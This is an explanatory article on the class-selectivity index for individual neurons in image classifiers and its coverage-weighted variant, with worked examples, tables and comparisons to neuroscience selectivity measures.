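# The class-selectivity index for individual neurons and its coverage-weighted form

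## What it means for a neuron to be selective for a class

The class-selectivity index is a score for a single neuron in an artificial neural network that sorts images into classes. It compares the neuron's average response to the class that excites it most with its average response to all the other classes. A neuron with the same average response to every class scores 0, and a neuron that responds to only one class scores 1. Researchers use the index to describe how specialised a network's neurons are, and some have used it to judge whether a network has learned the right property of its images or a misleading one. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experimenters had scored animal neurons in much the same way for decades before the index reached machine learning in 2018.

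### Classifiers, neurons and activations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes, one for each digit. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures of objects and animals, and the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. During training, an algorithm gives the network labelled pictures and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the output matches the labels more often. The labels apply only to the final output. No one assigns classes to the neurons in the middle of the network, so any specialisation they show develops during training.

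A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons, which many papers call units. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation for a given picture. In many vision networks the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Average activations therefore can't be negative, which keeps a score based on a ratio of averages within fixed limits. Exact zeros are also common, so a neuron can be described as active or inactive for a given picture. A neuron that stays at zero for every picture is called a "dead" unit.

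Many vision networks have convolutional layers, in which a neuron applies the same weights at every position of the picture and produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with one value per position. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which brought the index into machine learning, treats each feature map as one unit and averages it over its positions to get a single number per picture. Later work has kept this convention. Averaging discards some information. A map with an activation of 5.0 at two positions out of a hundred, and zero elsewhere, averages only 0.1, even if those two positions precisely mark the tip of an ear.

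The last layer, the output, has one neuron per class, and the neuron with the largest value determines the answer. Output neurons have to be class-selective for the network to classify, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020) left them out of their measurements in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. The layer just before the output is more informative. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the output neurons compute their values from this layer alone, so a property of the picture can affect the answer only if the layer's activations encode it. These activations are often called "learned representations", and Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) computed their version of the index from them in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*.

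### What "specialised" can mean

Meta AI (2020), in a plain-language account of Leavitt and Morcos's research, gives the textbook example of a selective neuron, one that activates for images of cats and not for other types of image. It also mentions neurons that activate most strongly for Labrador retrievers, in networks trained on many kinds of picture. The second description is a weaker claim, because a neuron could respond most strongly to Labradors and almost as strongly to every other breed of dog. An index has to put both kinds of neuron on one scale.

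Other neurons respond a little to many classes. A neuron with an average activation of 1.2 for cats, 1.1 for dogs, 1.0 for horses and 0.2 for both trucks and ships separates animals from vehicles rather well, but it doesn't single out any class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of how much information a unit carries, because a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which captures information about several classes at once, and got qualitatively similar results.

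*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses "monosemantic" for a neuron that responds to one visual feature and "polysemantic" for one that responds to several unrelated features. Features need not correspond to classes. For example, a neuron that responds only to fur is monosemantic, but it will be active for cats, dogs and bears.

A neuron that is rarely active can still score as perfectly selective. If it responds to only two cat pictures in a hundred and to nothing else, its average activation for cats is small but its average for all other classes is zero, so a comparison of averages makes it perfectly selective for cats. To lower the scores of such neurons, Barsbey and colleagues, whose networks had many inactive neurons, multiplied the index by coverage, the share of the favoured class for which the neuron is active.

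### The index before machine learning

Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings around 1960, neuroscientists have known that many neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a bar or edge at one particular angle and weakly to others. To put a number on this, an experimenter shows the animal bars at several angles, takes the angle with the strongest response as the preferred one, and compares it with the angle at 90 degrees to it. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, give the widely used orientation selectivity index as

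OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth),

where R_pref is the response at the preferred angle and R_orth the response at the orthogonal one. A cell that fires nine times a second at its preferred angle and three times a second at the other scores (9 − 3) / (9 + 3) = 0.5. A cell with rates of 90 and 30 would score the same, because the division removes the overall strength of the response. For motion, the direction selectivity index has the same form, with the opposite, or "null", direction in place of the orthogonal angle.

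The orientation index is still in use. Moslemi, Sarabadani and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated visual cortex in *A Bayes–Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity*. Their model neurons produced values between −1 and +1, so the researchers had to rescale these to between 0 and 1 before computing the ratio, whereas ReLU networks don't need rescaling.

Mazurek and colleagues also show that noise can make an unselective cell look selective. They simulated a cell with no orientation preference, added random noise to ten trials per direction, and obtained a score of 0.58 on a variant of the index that divides by the preferred response alone. That corresponds to roughly 0.41 on the formula above. This happens because the experimenter chooses the preferred direction after seeing which response is largest, so chance differences always count towards selectivity. A class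 index has the same problem, since its preferred class is also whichever one produces the largest response. Averaging over many images per class reduces the effect.

Unlike angle and direction, which are simple physical properties, a class such as "cat" has to be learned. Neuroscientists have used the same calculation for learned stimuli. In *Experience-Dependent Sharpening of Visual Shape Selectivity in Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2005) recorded from 186 neurons in monkeys that had learned to sort computer-made blends of cats and dogs into two categories. They scored each neuron by taking the difference between its responses to its best and worst stimuli and dividing it by the sum of those responses. Selectivity was stronger for pictures at the angle used in training than for rotated copies, although the average firing rate was no higher.

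This score still concerned individual pictures. Swaminathan and Freedman (2012), in *Preferential encoding of visual categories in parietal cortex compared with prefrontal cortex*, measured selectivity for categories in monkeys that had learned to divide the full circle of motion directions into two halves. Their category-tuning index takes the difference in a neuron's firing between directions from different categories, subtracts the difference between directions within one category, and divides by the sum of the two differences. If firing differs by eight spikes a second across the boundary and by two within a category, the score is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. The lowest possible score is −1, for a neuron whose firing differs between directions within a category but not across the boundary.

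Morcos and colleagues describe their metric as inspired by the selectivity indices common in systems neuroscience. They kept the difference divided by the sum, but replaced the preferred stimulus with the class that has the highest average activation, and the single comparison stimulus with the average over all the remaining classes. They computed the score in three networks of increasing size: a small fully connected one for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) had already used the name "class selectivity index" for a different metric, which starts from the labels of the images that activate a neuron most. Leavitt and Morcos adopted the version from Morcos and colleagues, as did *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which followed the scores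 of a 50-layer ImageNet network throughout training.

### Core and spurious features

A neuron's selectivity for a class is harder to interpret when another feature of the input also predicts the class. Colored MNIST, one of the datasets in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, consists of coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit appears in its own colour, except in 2.5% of cases. If the colour for sevens is green, for example, about 975 of every 1,000 training sevens are green. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit.

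The shape of the digit is a core feature because it predicts the class in both the training and test data, whereas colour is a spurious feature because it predicts the class only in the training data. A feature is core or spurious depending on whether its relation to the class holds in new data, so colour might well be the core feature in a dataset of ripe and unripe tomatoes.

A network that relies on colour alone can get about 97.5% of the training images right, and colour is easier to learn than shape. Barsbey and colleagues assume this difference in their problem setup, where the core feature is perfectly informative but harder to learn, and the spurious feature is easier to learn but not quite reliable. On the training images, a neuron that responds to green has a high average activation for sevens and a low one for everything else, so its class-selectivity index looks much like that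 of a neuron that responds to the shape of a seven. Looking at which pixels drive the neuron would not help, since the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

### Preference, reliable detection and use

A high score for sevens may suggest that the neuron responds more to sevens than to other digits, that its activation can distinguish a seven from another digit, and that the network needs the neuron to recognise sevens. One of these can be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

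A neuron prefers a class if it responds more, on average, to that class than to the rest. The original form of the index measures only this preference.

A neuron is a reliable detector to the extent that an observer can tell from its activation for a single picture whether that picture belongs to the class. The neuron that responds to two cats in a hundred has an extreme preference but is nearly useless as a detector. In principle, a neuron can also have a weak preference and be a perfect detector. If its activation is 10 for every cat and 9 for every other picture, the averages are so close that its selectivity is only (10 − 9) / (10 + 9), or about 0.05. A threshold at 9.5 would still find every cat without error, because the responses to cats and to other pictures don't overlap.

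Swaminathan and Freedman found this difference in real neurons. They state that their category-tuning index does not measure reliability, and they also estimated how well an ideal observer could name the category from a neuron's firing on a single trial. In this single-trial analysis, category signals were stronger in the parietal cortex than in the prefrontal cortex while the monkeys were looking at the first stimulus (P = 0.005). The index, which is based on averages, did not differ significantly between the two areas (P = 0.296).

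A network uses a neuron for classification if it would classify worse without it. Even a neuron that detects a class very well may not meet this test, and Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, found a similar uncertainty in monkeys. They recorded from 216 motion-sensitive neurons while the animals judged which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. Most of the neurons were about as sensitive to weak motion as the whole animal was. Britten and colleagues point out that the animal's decision could rest on a handful of such cells, or on a much larger pool if the neurons in it tend to fire together.

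Artificial networks pose the same problem. Leavitt and Morcos note that several neurons may carry the same information, in which case removing any one of them does little harm even if the information is vital. Meta AI asks whether class selectivity is like a car's engine, which propels the car, or like its exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. Researchers can test this far more easily in a trained classifier than in an animal, by switching units off one at a time. When Morcos and colleagues did so, a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's performance fell.

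## How the index is computed

To compute the index, a researcher needs a trained network and a set of labelled pictures, usually ones not used in training. The researcher runs each picture through the network once and records the activations, then calculates each neuron's index from averages of its activations.

### From activations to class means

The calculation uses a neuron's activation after the nonlinearity (here the ReLU). In a convolutional layer, the researcher then averages the feature map over its positions. The order of these steps affects the result. If a small map has the values −3, 12, 16 and 4, applying the ReLU first turns the −3 into 0 and gives an average of 8, while averaging first gives 7.25. A vision transformer computes an activation for each patch of the image. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) averaged over the patches in the same way for a closely related score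 in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*.

Averaging these numbers over all the pictures of one class then gives the neuron's class-conditional mean for that class. The table shows an invented neuron in a network with four classes, tested on four pictures of each. The feature map above is for the first cat picture.

| Class | Activation for each picture | Class-conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
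| Cat | 8, 4, 7, 5 | 6.0 |
| Dog | 6, 0, 4, 2 | 3.0 |
| Ship | 0, 5, 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 |

Real test sets are larger. Leavitt and Morcos had 1,000 test pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 per class for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With few pictures per class, chance inflates the largest class mean.

### From class means to a score

The class with the largest mean is the neuron's preferred class. Here it is cats, with a mean of μ_max = 6.0. The average of the remaining class means is μ_rest = (3.0 + 1.5 + 0.0) / 3 = 1.5. The class-selectivity index, or CSI, divides the difference between these two numbers by their sum:

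CSI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

The example neuron scores (6.0 − 1.5) / (6.0 + 1.5) = 0.6.

The score depends only on averages, so it isn't affected by the fact that one of the dog pictures in the table excites the neuron more than two of the cat pictures do. It also doesn't depend on how activation is distributed among the other classes. If dogs had a mean of 4.5 and ships and trucks a mean of zero, μ_rest would still be 1.5 and the score would still be 0.6, even though the mean for cats would be only a third higher than the mean for dogs.

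When classes differ in size, the score depends on how μ_rest is averaged. Wang and colleagues average the means of the remaining classes, so each class counts equally. Pooling their pictures instead would give large classes more weight. With the same class means but eight dogs, two ships and two trucks, the pooled average would be 2.25 instead of 1.5, and the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. The two methods agree when every class has the same number of pictures, as in the standard test sets of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

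A dead neuron has a mean activation of zero for every class, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Morcos and colleagues give such neurons a score of 0. Leavitt and Morcos get the same result by adding a small constant, ε = 10⁻⁷, to the denominator, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* uses 10⁻⁶. A constant of 10⁻⁷ changes the example neuron's score by less than a hundred-millionth. It also has almost no effect on rarely active neurons: the neuron that responds to only two cats in a hundred still scores 0.99999 if its activation for those two is 1.0.

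### The score as a ratio

The score is easier to interpret as a ratio. If r = μ_max / μ_rest is the number of times more strongly the neuron responds to its preferred class than to the average of the others, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by μ_rest gives

CSI = (r − 1) / (r + 1), and therefore r = (1 + CSI) / (1 − CSI).

| Ratio r | CSI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
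| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.5 means a threefold preference, and a score of 0.9 means a nineteenfold one. The same increase in score reflects a larger increase in preference at higher scores. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the preference ratio from 3 to 4, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 9 to 19.

Scores in real networks are often low. Leavitt and Morcos measured an average of 0.22 in ResNet20, a 20-layer network, and 0.35 in a network modelled on VGG16, both trained on CIFAR-10. A neuron with a score of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest, and one with a score of 0.35 about 2.1 times as strongly.

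### Rescaling and shifting a neuron

As with the orientation index, multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same positive number leaves its score unchanged. If the example neuron's activations double, its means become 12 and 3, and the score is still 9 / 15 = 0.6. This property is sensible because doubling a neuron's activations and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs.

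Adding a constant c to every activation does change the score. The constant cancels in the difference but counts twice in the sum:

CSI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + 2c).

With c = 3, the example neuron's means become 9.0 and 4.5, and its score falls from 0.6 to 0.33. The differences between its responses to cats, dogs, ships and trucks do not change.

The index's sensitivity to shifts is harder to justify, because a shift can also leave the network's answers unchanged. The earlier neuron, with an activation of 10 for every cat and 9 for every other picture, scores about 0.05. Each neuron adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum. In a fully connected layer, lowering this neuron's bias by 9 turns its activations into 1 and 0, and adjusting the biases in the next layer cancels the shift exactly. The network classifies every picture as before, but the neuron's score rises to 1.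 A neuron can therefore score low because its resting level is high, even if its response to the preferred class is perfectly distinct.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) avoids this problem by using a different denominator. It takes the difference between a neuron's mean for one subclass and its mean for the rest of the broader class, and divides it by the sum of the two standard deviations, which measure the spread around each mean. Adding a constant to every value changes neither the difference nor the spread. For two groups with means of 10 and 9 and standard deviations of 0.1, the result is 1 / 0.2 = 5, and it is still 5 after subtracting 9 from every value. However, this measure has no upper limit, so its values are harder to interpret than a score between 0 and 1.

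### Neurons that respond to several classes

A high score suggests a neuron devoted to one class, but a neuron that responds equally to several classes can also have one. Consider a network with C classes and a neuron whose mean is a for k of them and zero for the others. Its largest class mean is a. Of the remaining C − 1 classes, k − 1 also have a mean of a, so

μ_rest = a(k − 1) / (C − 1).

Putting both means into the formula and multiplying the top and bottom by (C − 1) / a gives

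CSI = (C − 1 − (k − 1)) / (C − 1 + (k − 1)) = (C − k) / (C + k − 2).

The result is 1 when k = 1 and 0 when k = C, as it should be. For values of k in between, it depends heavily on the number of classes.

| Classes that excite the neuron (k) | CSI with 10 classes | CSI with 200 classes | CSI with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
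| 10 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 100 | – | 0.34 | 0.82 |

A neuron that responds equally to two of CIFAR-10's ten classes scores 0.8. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to ten classes scores about 0.98, and a neuron can respond equally to as many as 53 and still score above 0.9. About 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a general dog detector that responds equally to all of them would still score about 0.79.

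μ_rest is an average over all the other classes, so when there are 999 of them, a few strong responses hardly raise it. The preferred class can also supply very little of the neuron's total activation. If every class has the same number of pictures, its share is r / (r + C − 1). For a neuron with a score of 0.9, where r is 19, that share is 68% with ten classes but less than 2% with 1,000.

Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. Leavitt and Morcos found an average of 0.35 in ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.22 in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. This difference alone doesn't show that ResNet18's neurons are more specialised, because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The difference between ResNet20 and the VGG16-like network is easier to interpret because both classify the same ten classes.

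The index can also be low for an informative neuron, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledged. If a neuron's ten class means are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9, μ_max is 1.9 and μ_rest is 1.4, so the score is only 0.15. But if activations for pictures of the same class never differ by more than 0.04, this neuron alone is enough to identify all ten classes. The neuron that responds equally to two of ten classes scores 0.8, even though it can't tell those two apart. Mutual information would rank the first neuron above the second.

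Leavitt and Morcos noted the same limit but kept the index, partly because it is easy to compute and resembles other widely used measures. Their main reason was that it is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it. They needed this property to include the index in a training loss.

### Negative activations

The index stays between 0 and 1 only if the class means can't be negative. With ReLU, μ_rest is at least zero and μ_max is at least as large as μ_rest, so the difference can't be negative or exceed the sum. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use other activation functions. One of the most common is GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. Large negative inputs come out close to zero, but moderately negative ones give negative outputs, down to about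 −0.17.

Small negative values can make the index invalid. A neuron with a mean of 1.0 for its preferred class and −0.1 for the rest would score 1.1 / 0.9 = 1.22, which is above the intended maximum of 1. For weaker neurons the results are erratic. Means of 0.10 and −0.08 give 0.18 / 0.02 = 9, while means of 0.06 and −0.08 give 0.14 / −0.02 = −7, even though the two neurons are almost the same and both respond more to the preferred class. Highly selective neurons are especially prone to this problem because their average response to the other classes is close to zero and can easily fall below it.

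One remedy is to subtract the minimum activation before computing the index, so that the lowest value becomes zero. Leavitt and Morcos did this for networks with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. This restores the range, but it changes a neuron's score, and the size of the shift can depend on a single picture. For instance, a neuron with means of 2.0 and 0.5 and a minimum of −1 has shifted means of 3.0 and 1.5, and a score of 0.33. If one extra picture produced an activation of −4 but left the original means almost unchanged, the shifted means would be 6.0 and 4.5, and the score would drop to 0.14.

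*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) uses a different remedy for a vision transformer with GELU units. Its denominator adds the absolute values of the two means, which keeps it positive and prevents scores above 1. However, when the means have opposite signs, the numerator and denominator are equal apart from the small constant ε. A neuron with means of 1.0 and −0.1 therefore scores almost 1, and so does a neuron with means of 0.01 and −0.01, although the second neuron barely responds to anything.

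Zhang and colleagues also replaced μ_rest with the mean over all classes, including the preferred one. This makes little difference on ImageNet, where they applied it, but a large difference when there are few classes. The four-class example neuron has an overall mean of 2.625, so it would score 0.39 instead of 0.6. Even a ReLU neuron that responds to only one class can score at most (C − 1) / (C + 1), which is 0.6 for four classes and 0.998 for 1,000. A published "selectivity" value is therefore hard to interpret without the exact formula and the activation function.

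### Averaging over neurons and layers

Studies often report one score for a whole network. Leavitt and Morcos compute it by averaging over the neurons in each layer and then averaging the layer scores, so that every layer counts equally. Averaging over all neurons at once would be simpler, but deeper layers usually have more neurons and would dominate the result.

The choice between averaging over all feature maps and averaging layer by layer can matter a good deal when selectivity varies with depth. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth in both their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Their 11-layer CIFAR-10 network has 64 feature maps in each of the first two layers and 512 in each of the last three. The last three layers contain 55% of the feature maps but are only 27% of the layers. If they had an average score of 0.6 and the other eight layers 0.2, averaging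 over all feature maps would give 0.42, while averaging layer by layer would give 0.31.

Neither method preserves the differences between layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports separate averages for four modules (groups of layers) in a 50-layer network. In all four, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs it fell quickly in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Within each of the last two modules, later layers were more selective than earlier ones, while within the first module they were less selective.

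Averaging scores across a layer hides differences between neurons in the same way. An average of 0.22 could come from a layer where every neuron scores 0.22, or from one where 22% of the neurons each respond to only one class and the rest have no preference. In the second case, the selective neurons might all prefer the same class, since the average doesn't show which classes they prefer. An average score also can't be converted into an average preference. Two neurons with scores of 0 and 0.9 average 0.45, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.6, but their ratios are 1 and 19.

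Dead neurons pull the average down. If 80 active neurons score 0.5 and 20 dead neurons score 0, the average is 0.4, although no neuron in the layer has that score. Leavitt and Morcos saw this in ResNet20 networks trained to be more selective. Stronger pressure towards selectivity left more neurons dead, and the network's average score no longer changed consistently with the pressure. When they removed the dead neurons from the calculation, the relationship became more consistent.

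## How coverage weighting changes the score

Some neurons score 1 although they hardly ever respond, like the neuron that responds to only two cats in a hundred. In an appendix, Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a neuron that activates for ten pictures of cats and nothing else. It gets the same score as a neuron that responds to every cat and nothing else.

Leavitt and Morcos contrast this with the neuron's precision. For CIFAR-10, they take the 1,000 test pictures that activate the neuron most and calculate the share that belongs to the most common class among them. The neuron that responds to only ten cats has a precision of 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.10 for ten classes. Those ten cats take the first ten places, and the other 990 places are filled arbitrarily from the 9,990 pictures with an activation of zero. Since 990 of those pictures are cats, about 98 more cats get in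 by chance, for a total of about 108. A neuron that responds to all 1,000 cats and nothing else has a precision of 1.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) give an even more extreme example in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. In their generated data for ten classes of 100 pictures, a neuron that responds to a single picture also scores 1.

Chance alone can make neurons of this kind look very selective. Suppose a test set has 200 classes of 50 pictures each, the size of Tiny ImageNet's, and a neuron responds only to ten pictures picked at random, equally to each. If the pictures come from ten different classes, the neuron scores 0.91 even though it has no real preference for any class. Any neuron that responds equally to ten of the 200 classes, and only to those, gets the same score.

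### The coverage factor

To correct for this, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the index by the neuron's coverage of its preferred class:

coverage-weighted CSI = ρ_max × (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε).

Here ρ_max is the coverage, the share of preferred-class pictures that activate the neuron, and ε is the small constant used for dead neurons. The ten-cat neuron is active for 10 of 1,000 cats, so its coverage is 0.01 and its score falls from 1 to 0.01. The random neuron responds to one in 50 pictures of its preferred class, so its score falls from 0.91 to about 0.02.

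Barsbey and colleagues added the coverage weighting because many activations in their networks were zero. The proportion of zeros also varied between the networks they compared and tended to increase with the learning rate (the size of the steps in training). With the unweighted index, a network could get a higher average simply because its neurons were inactive for more pictures.

It helps to split each class mean into two parts:

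class mean = (share of pictures that activate the neuron) × (mean activation when active).

For the preferred class, μ_max = ρ_max × s_max, where ρ_max is the coverage and s_max is the mean activation over the pictures that activate the neuron. If no other class activates the neuron, μ_rest is zero and the unweighted index becomes ρ_max s_max / (ρ_max s_max), which is 1 for any coverage above zero. Four invented neurons with the same mean for cats illustrate this.

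| Cats that activate the neuron | Mean when active | Mean for all cats | CSI | Coverage-weighted CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a neuron also responds to other classes, lower coverage reduces the weighted score in two ways. It reduces μ_max, which lowers the unweighted index, and that index is then multiplied by the coverage. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 1 whenever it responds to a cat and a mean of 0.2 for the other classes, full coverage gives (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.67 on both versions. With 90% coverage, μ_max is 0.9, the unweighted index is 0.64, and the weighted score is 0.57.

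Gale and colleagues measured a neuron in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, that responds most to monarch butterflies. Its index is 0.92, which means its average activation is about 24 times as high for monarchs as for other pictures. Both the frequency and the strength of its responses contribute to this difference. The neuron is active for 94% of monarchs (all but 72 of 1,241) but only about 17% of other pictures, so it is about 5.5 times as likely to respond to a monarch. When it responds, its activation is on average a little over four times as high for monarchs. Coverage weighting would lower its score only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.87.

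### Reading the weighted score

Since the unweighted index of a ReLU neuron can't exceed 1, the weighted score can't exceed the coverage. A neuron that responds to 30% of its preferred class scores at most 0.3, however exclusive its responses are. The weighted score can't exceed the unweighted index either, so a score above 0.9 requires both the index and the coverage to be above 0.9.

Lower scores are more ambiguous. A weighted score of 0.5 could come from a neuron that responds to half the cats and nothing else, or from one that responds to every picture but three times as strongly to cats. Researchers can therefore no longer convert a score to a preference ratio. To find out why a neuron scores 0.5, they need its coverage and its unweighted index separately.

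The weighted score still doesn't change when all of a neuron's activations double, because the same pictures activate it. Shifting the activations can change the unweighted index but leave the weighted score the same. For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for half the cats and 2 for the other half, and an activation of 2 for half the other pictures and 0 for the rest. Its means are 3 and 1, so it scores 0.5, and with full coverage the weighted score is also 0.5. Lowering its bias by 2 sets its activations to 0 for all the other pictures and for the half of the cats with the weaker response. The unweighted index doubles to 1, but coverage falls to 0.5, so the weighted score stays at 0.5.

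In this example, the gain in exclusivity exactly offsets the loss in coverage, though it may not in other cases. A neuron can always become more exclusive by responding only to the strongest evidence, but the weighted score includes a penalty for the pictures it then misses.

### A re-ranking of three neurons

The weighting can reverse the order of neurons. Consider three invented neurons whose preferred class is cats, in a test set with 1,000 cats.

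| Neuron | Behaviour | μ_max | μ_rest | CSI | Coverage | Coverage-weighted CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Active for 10 cats and nothing else | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | Active for 90% of cats, at strength 1, with a mean of 0.2 elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| C | Active for every picture, somewhat more for cats | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The unweighted index ranks the three neurons A, B, C, and the weighted one ranks them B, C, A. Moving B to the top is easy to defend, since it responds to 900 cats and A to only ten. Putting C above A is harder to defend, because A is active only for cats, while C responds to everything and its means differ by only a factor of 1.5. The weighted score penalizes A more for not responding to 990 cats than it penalizes C for its weak preference. That may be appropriate for testing whether a layer responds broadly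 to its classes, but perhaps not for finding neurons whose activity identifies a class.

The average of the three falls from 0.61 to 0.26, and nearly all of the drop comes from A. Barsbey and colleagues' weighted averages are therefore not directly comparable with Leavitt and Morcos's unweighted ones. A low weighted average could reflect weak preferences, low coverage or both.

### Coverage in real networks

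It is hard to say how often the correction reorders real neurons, because Barsbey and colleagues don't compare weighted and unweighted scores neuron by neuron. They report the weighted score as an average over a layer, and their one analysis of separate neurons compares the index for classes with the same index for the misleading feature.

Gale and colleagues published measurements that allow this comparison for a few neurons. They examined units (feature maps) that earlier researchers had labelled "bus detectors" because their active regions overlapped with the buses in labelled pictures. For each unit, they give the index for buses and the share of 300 bus pictures that produce an activation above zero. Multiplying the two gives the weighted score. The table shows all seven such units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes. Precision is the share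 of buses among the 100 pictures that activate the unit most.

| Unit | Buses that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | CSI | Coverage-weighted CSI | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 131 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 191 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 443 | 95.3% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 113 | 97.4% | 41.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
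| 145 | 97.3% | 61.7% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 333 | 99.0% | 71.4% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Coverage weighting barely changes the scores. Unit 191 overtakes unit 131, though the gaps between their scores are about as small as the measurement error. The new order looks better because unit 191 has much higher precision. In 42 units of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, coverage was at least 96%, so weighting would lower no score by more than about 0.03.

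These units are a favourable sample, though, because researchers picked them for responding to buses. High coverage is therefore expected, and the neurons that the correction targets would not have been picked.

Leavitt and Morcos worried that a network trained for high selectivity might score highly in a trivial way, with each unit inactive for most pictures and responding weakly to the rest, so they measured how many pictures activate each unit. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, almost every unit was active for almost every picture, even under moderate pressure towards selectivity. Coverage must therefore be close to 1 for nearly all units, and the weighted and unweighted scores would be almost identical.

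Averaging over positions is a likely reason, because the average of a ReLU feature map is zero only if the map is zero at every position. If each of 49 positions were independently zero 90% of the time, the whole map would be zero for only about 0.6% of pictures. Real positions are not independent, since a map that responds to wheels will be zero everywhere in a picture without wheels. Unit 131 in the table is zero for 78% of the pictures without buses, so averaged maps can be sparse in some networks.

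The factor probably matters more in the fully connected networks that Barsbey and colleagues trained, where each neuron produces a single number and exact zeros are common. It may also matter in their residual networks when the images are small. The standard ResNet18 shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, so a CIFAR-10 image at its original 32 by 32 pixels ends up as a map with one position, and a zero there is not averaged with other values.

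### What counts as active

Barsbey and colleagues define coverage only in words. They give no threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and refer readers to the public code for implementation details. In a ReLU network, the natural reading is that a neuron is active whenever its activation is above zero.

A problem with this reading is that tiny activations can greatly raise the weighted score. Suppose the ten-cat neuron has an activation of 10 for each of its ten cats and 0 for the other 990. Raising those 990 activations to 0.001 would make almost no difference to the network's output, but it would raise both coverage and the weighted score from 0.01 to 1.

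A higher threshold would exclude such traces. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a similar measure, "samples coverage", to study descriptions of what neurons respond to. It is the share of pictures fitting a description for which the neuron's activation is within a stated range. But a fixed threshold would make the score depend on the neuron's scale. With a threshold of 0.1, a neuron with activations of 0.05 would have no coverage. Multiplying its activations by ten would give it full coverage, even if its outgoing weights were divided by ten so that its effect on the network stayed the same. A threshold at 1% of the neuron's largest activation avoids this problem but depends on a single picture.

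Another option is to replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, for example by dividing the square of the mean activation for the class by the mean of the squared activations. For a neuron that responds equally strongly to a share ρ of the class and not at all to the rest, this gives ρ. For the ten-cat neuron with its 990 traces, it still gives about 0.01. However, this measure also penalises uneven responses. A neuron with an activation of 1 for half the cats and 3 for the other half would get 0.8, although it responds to all of them.

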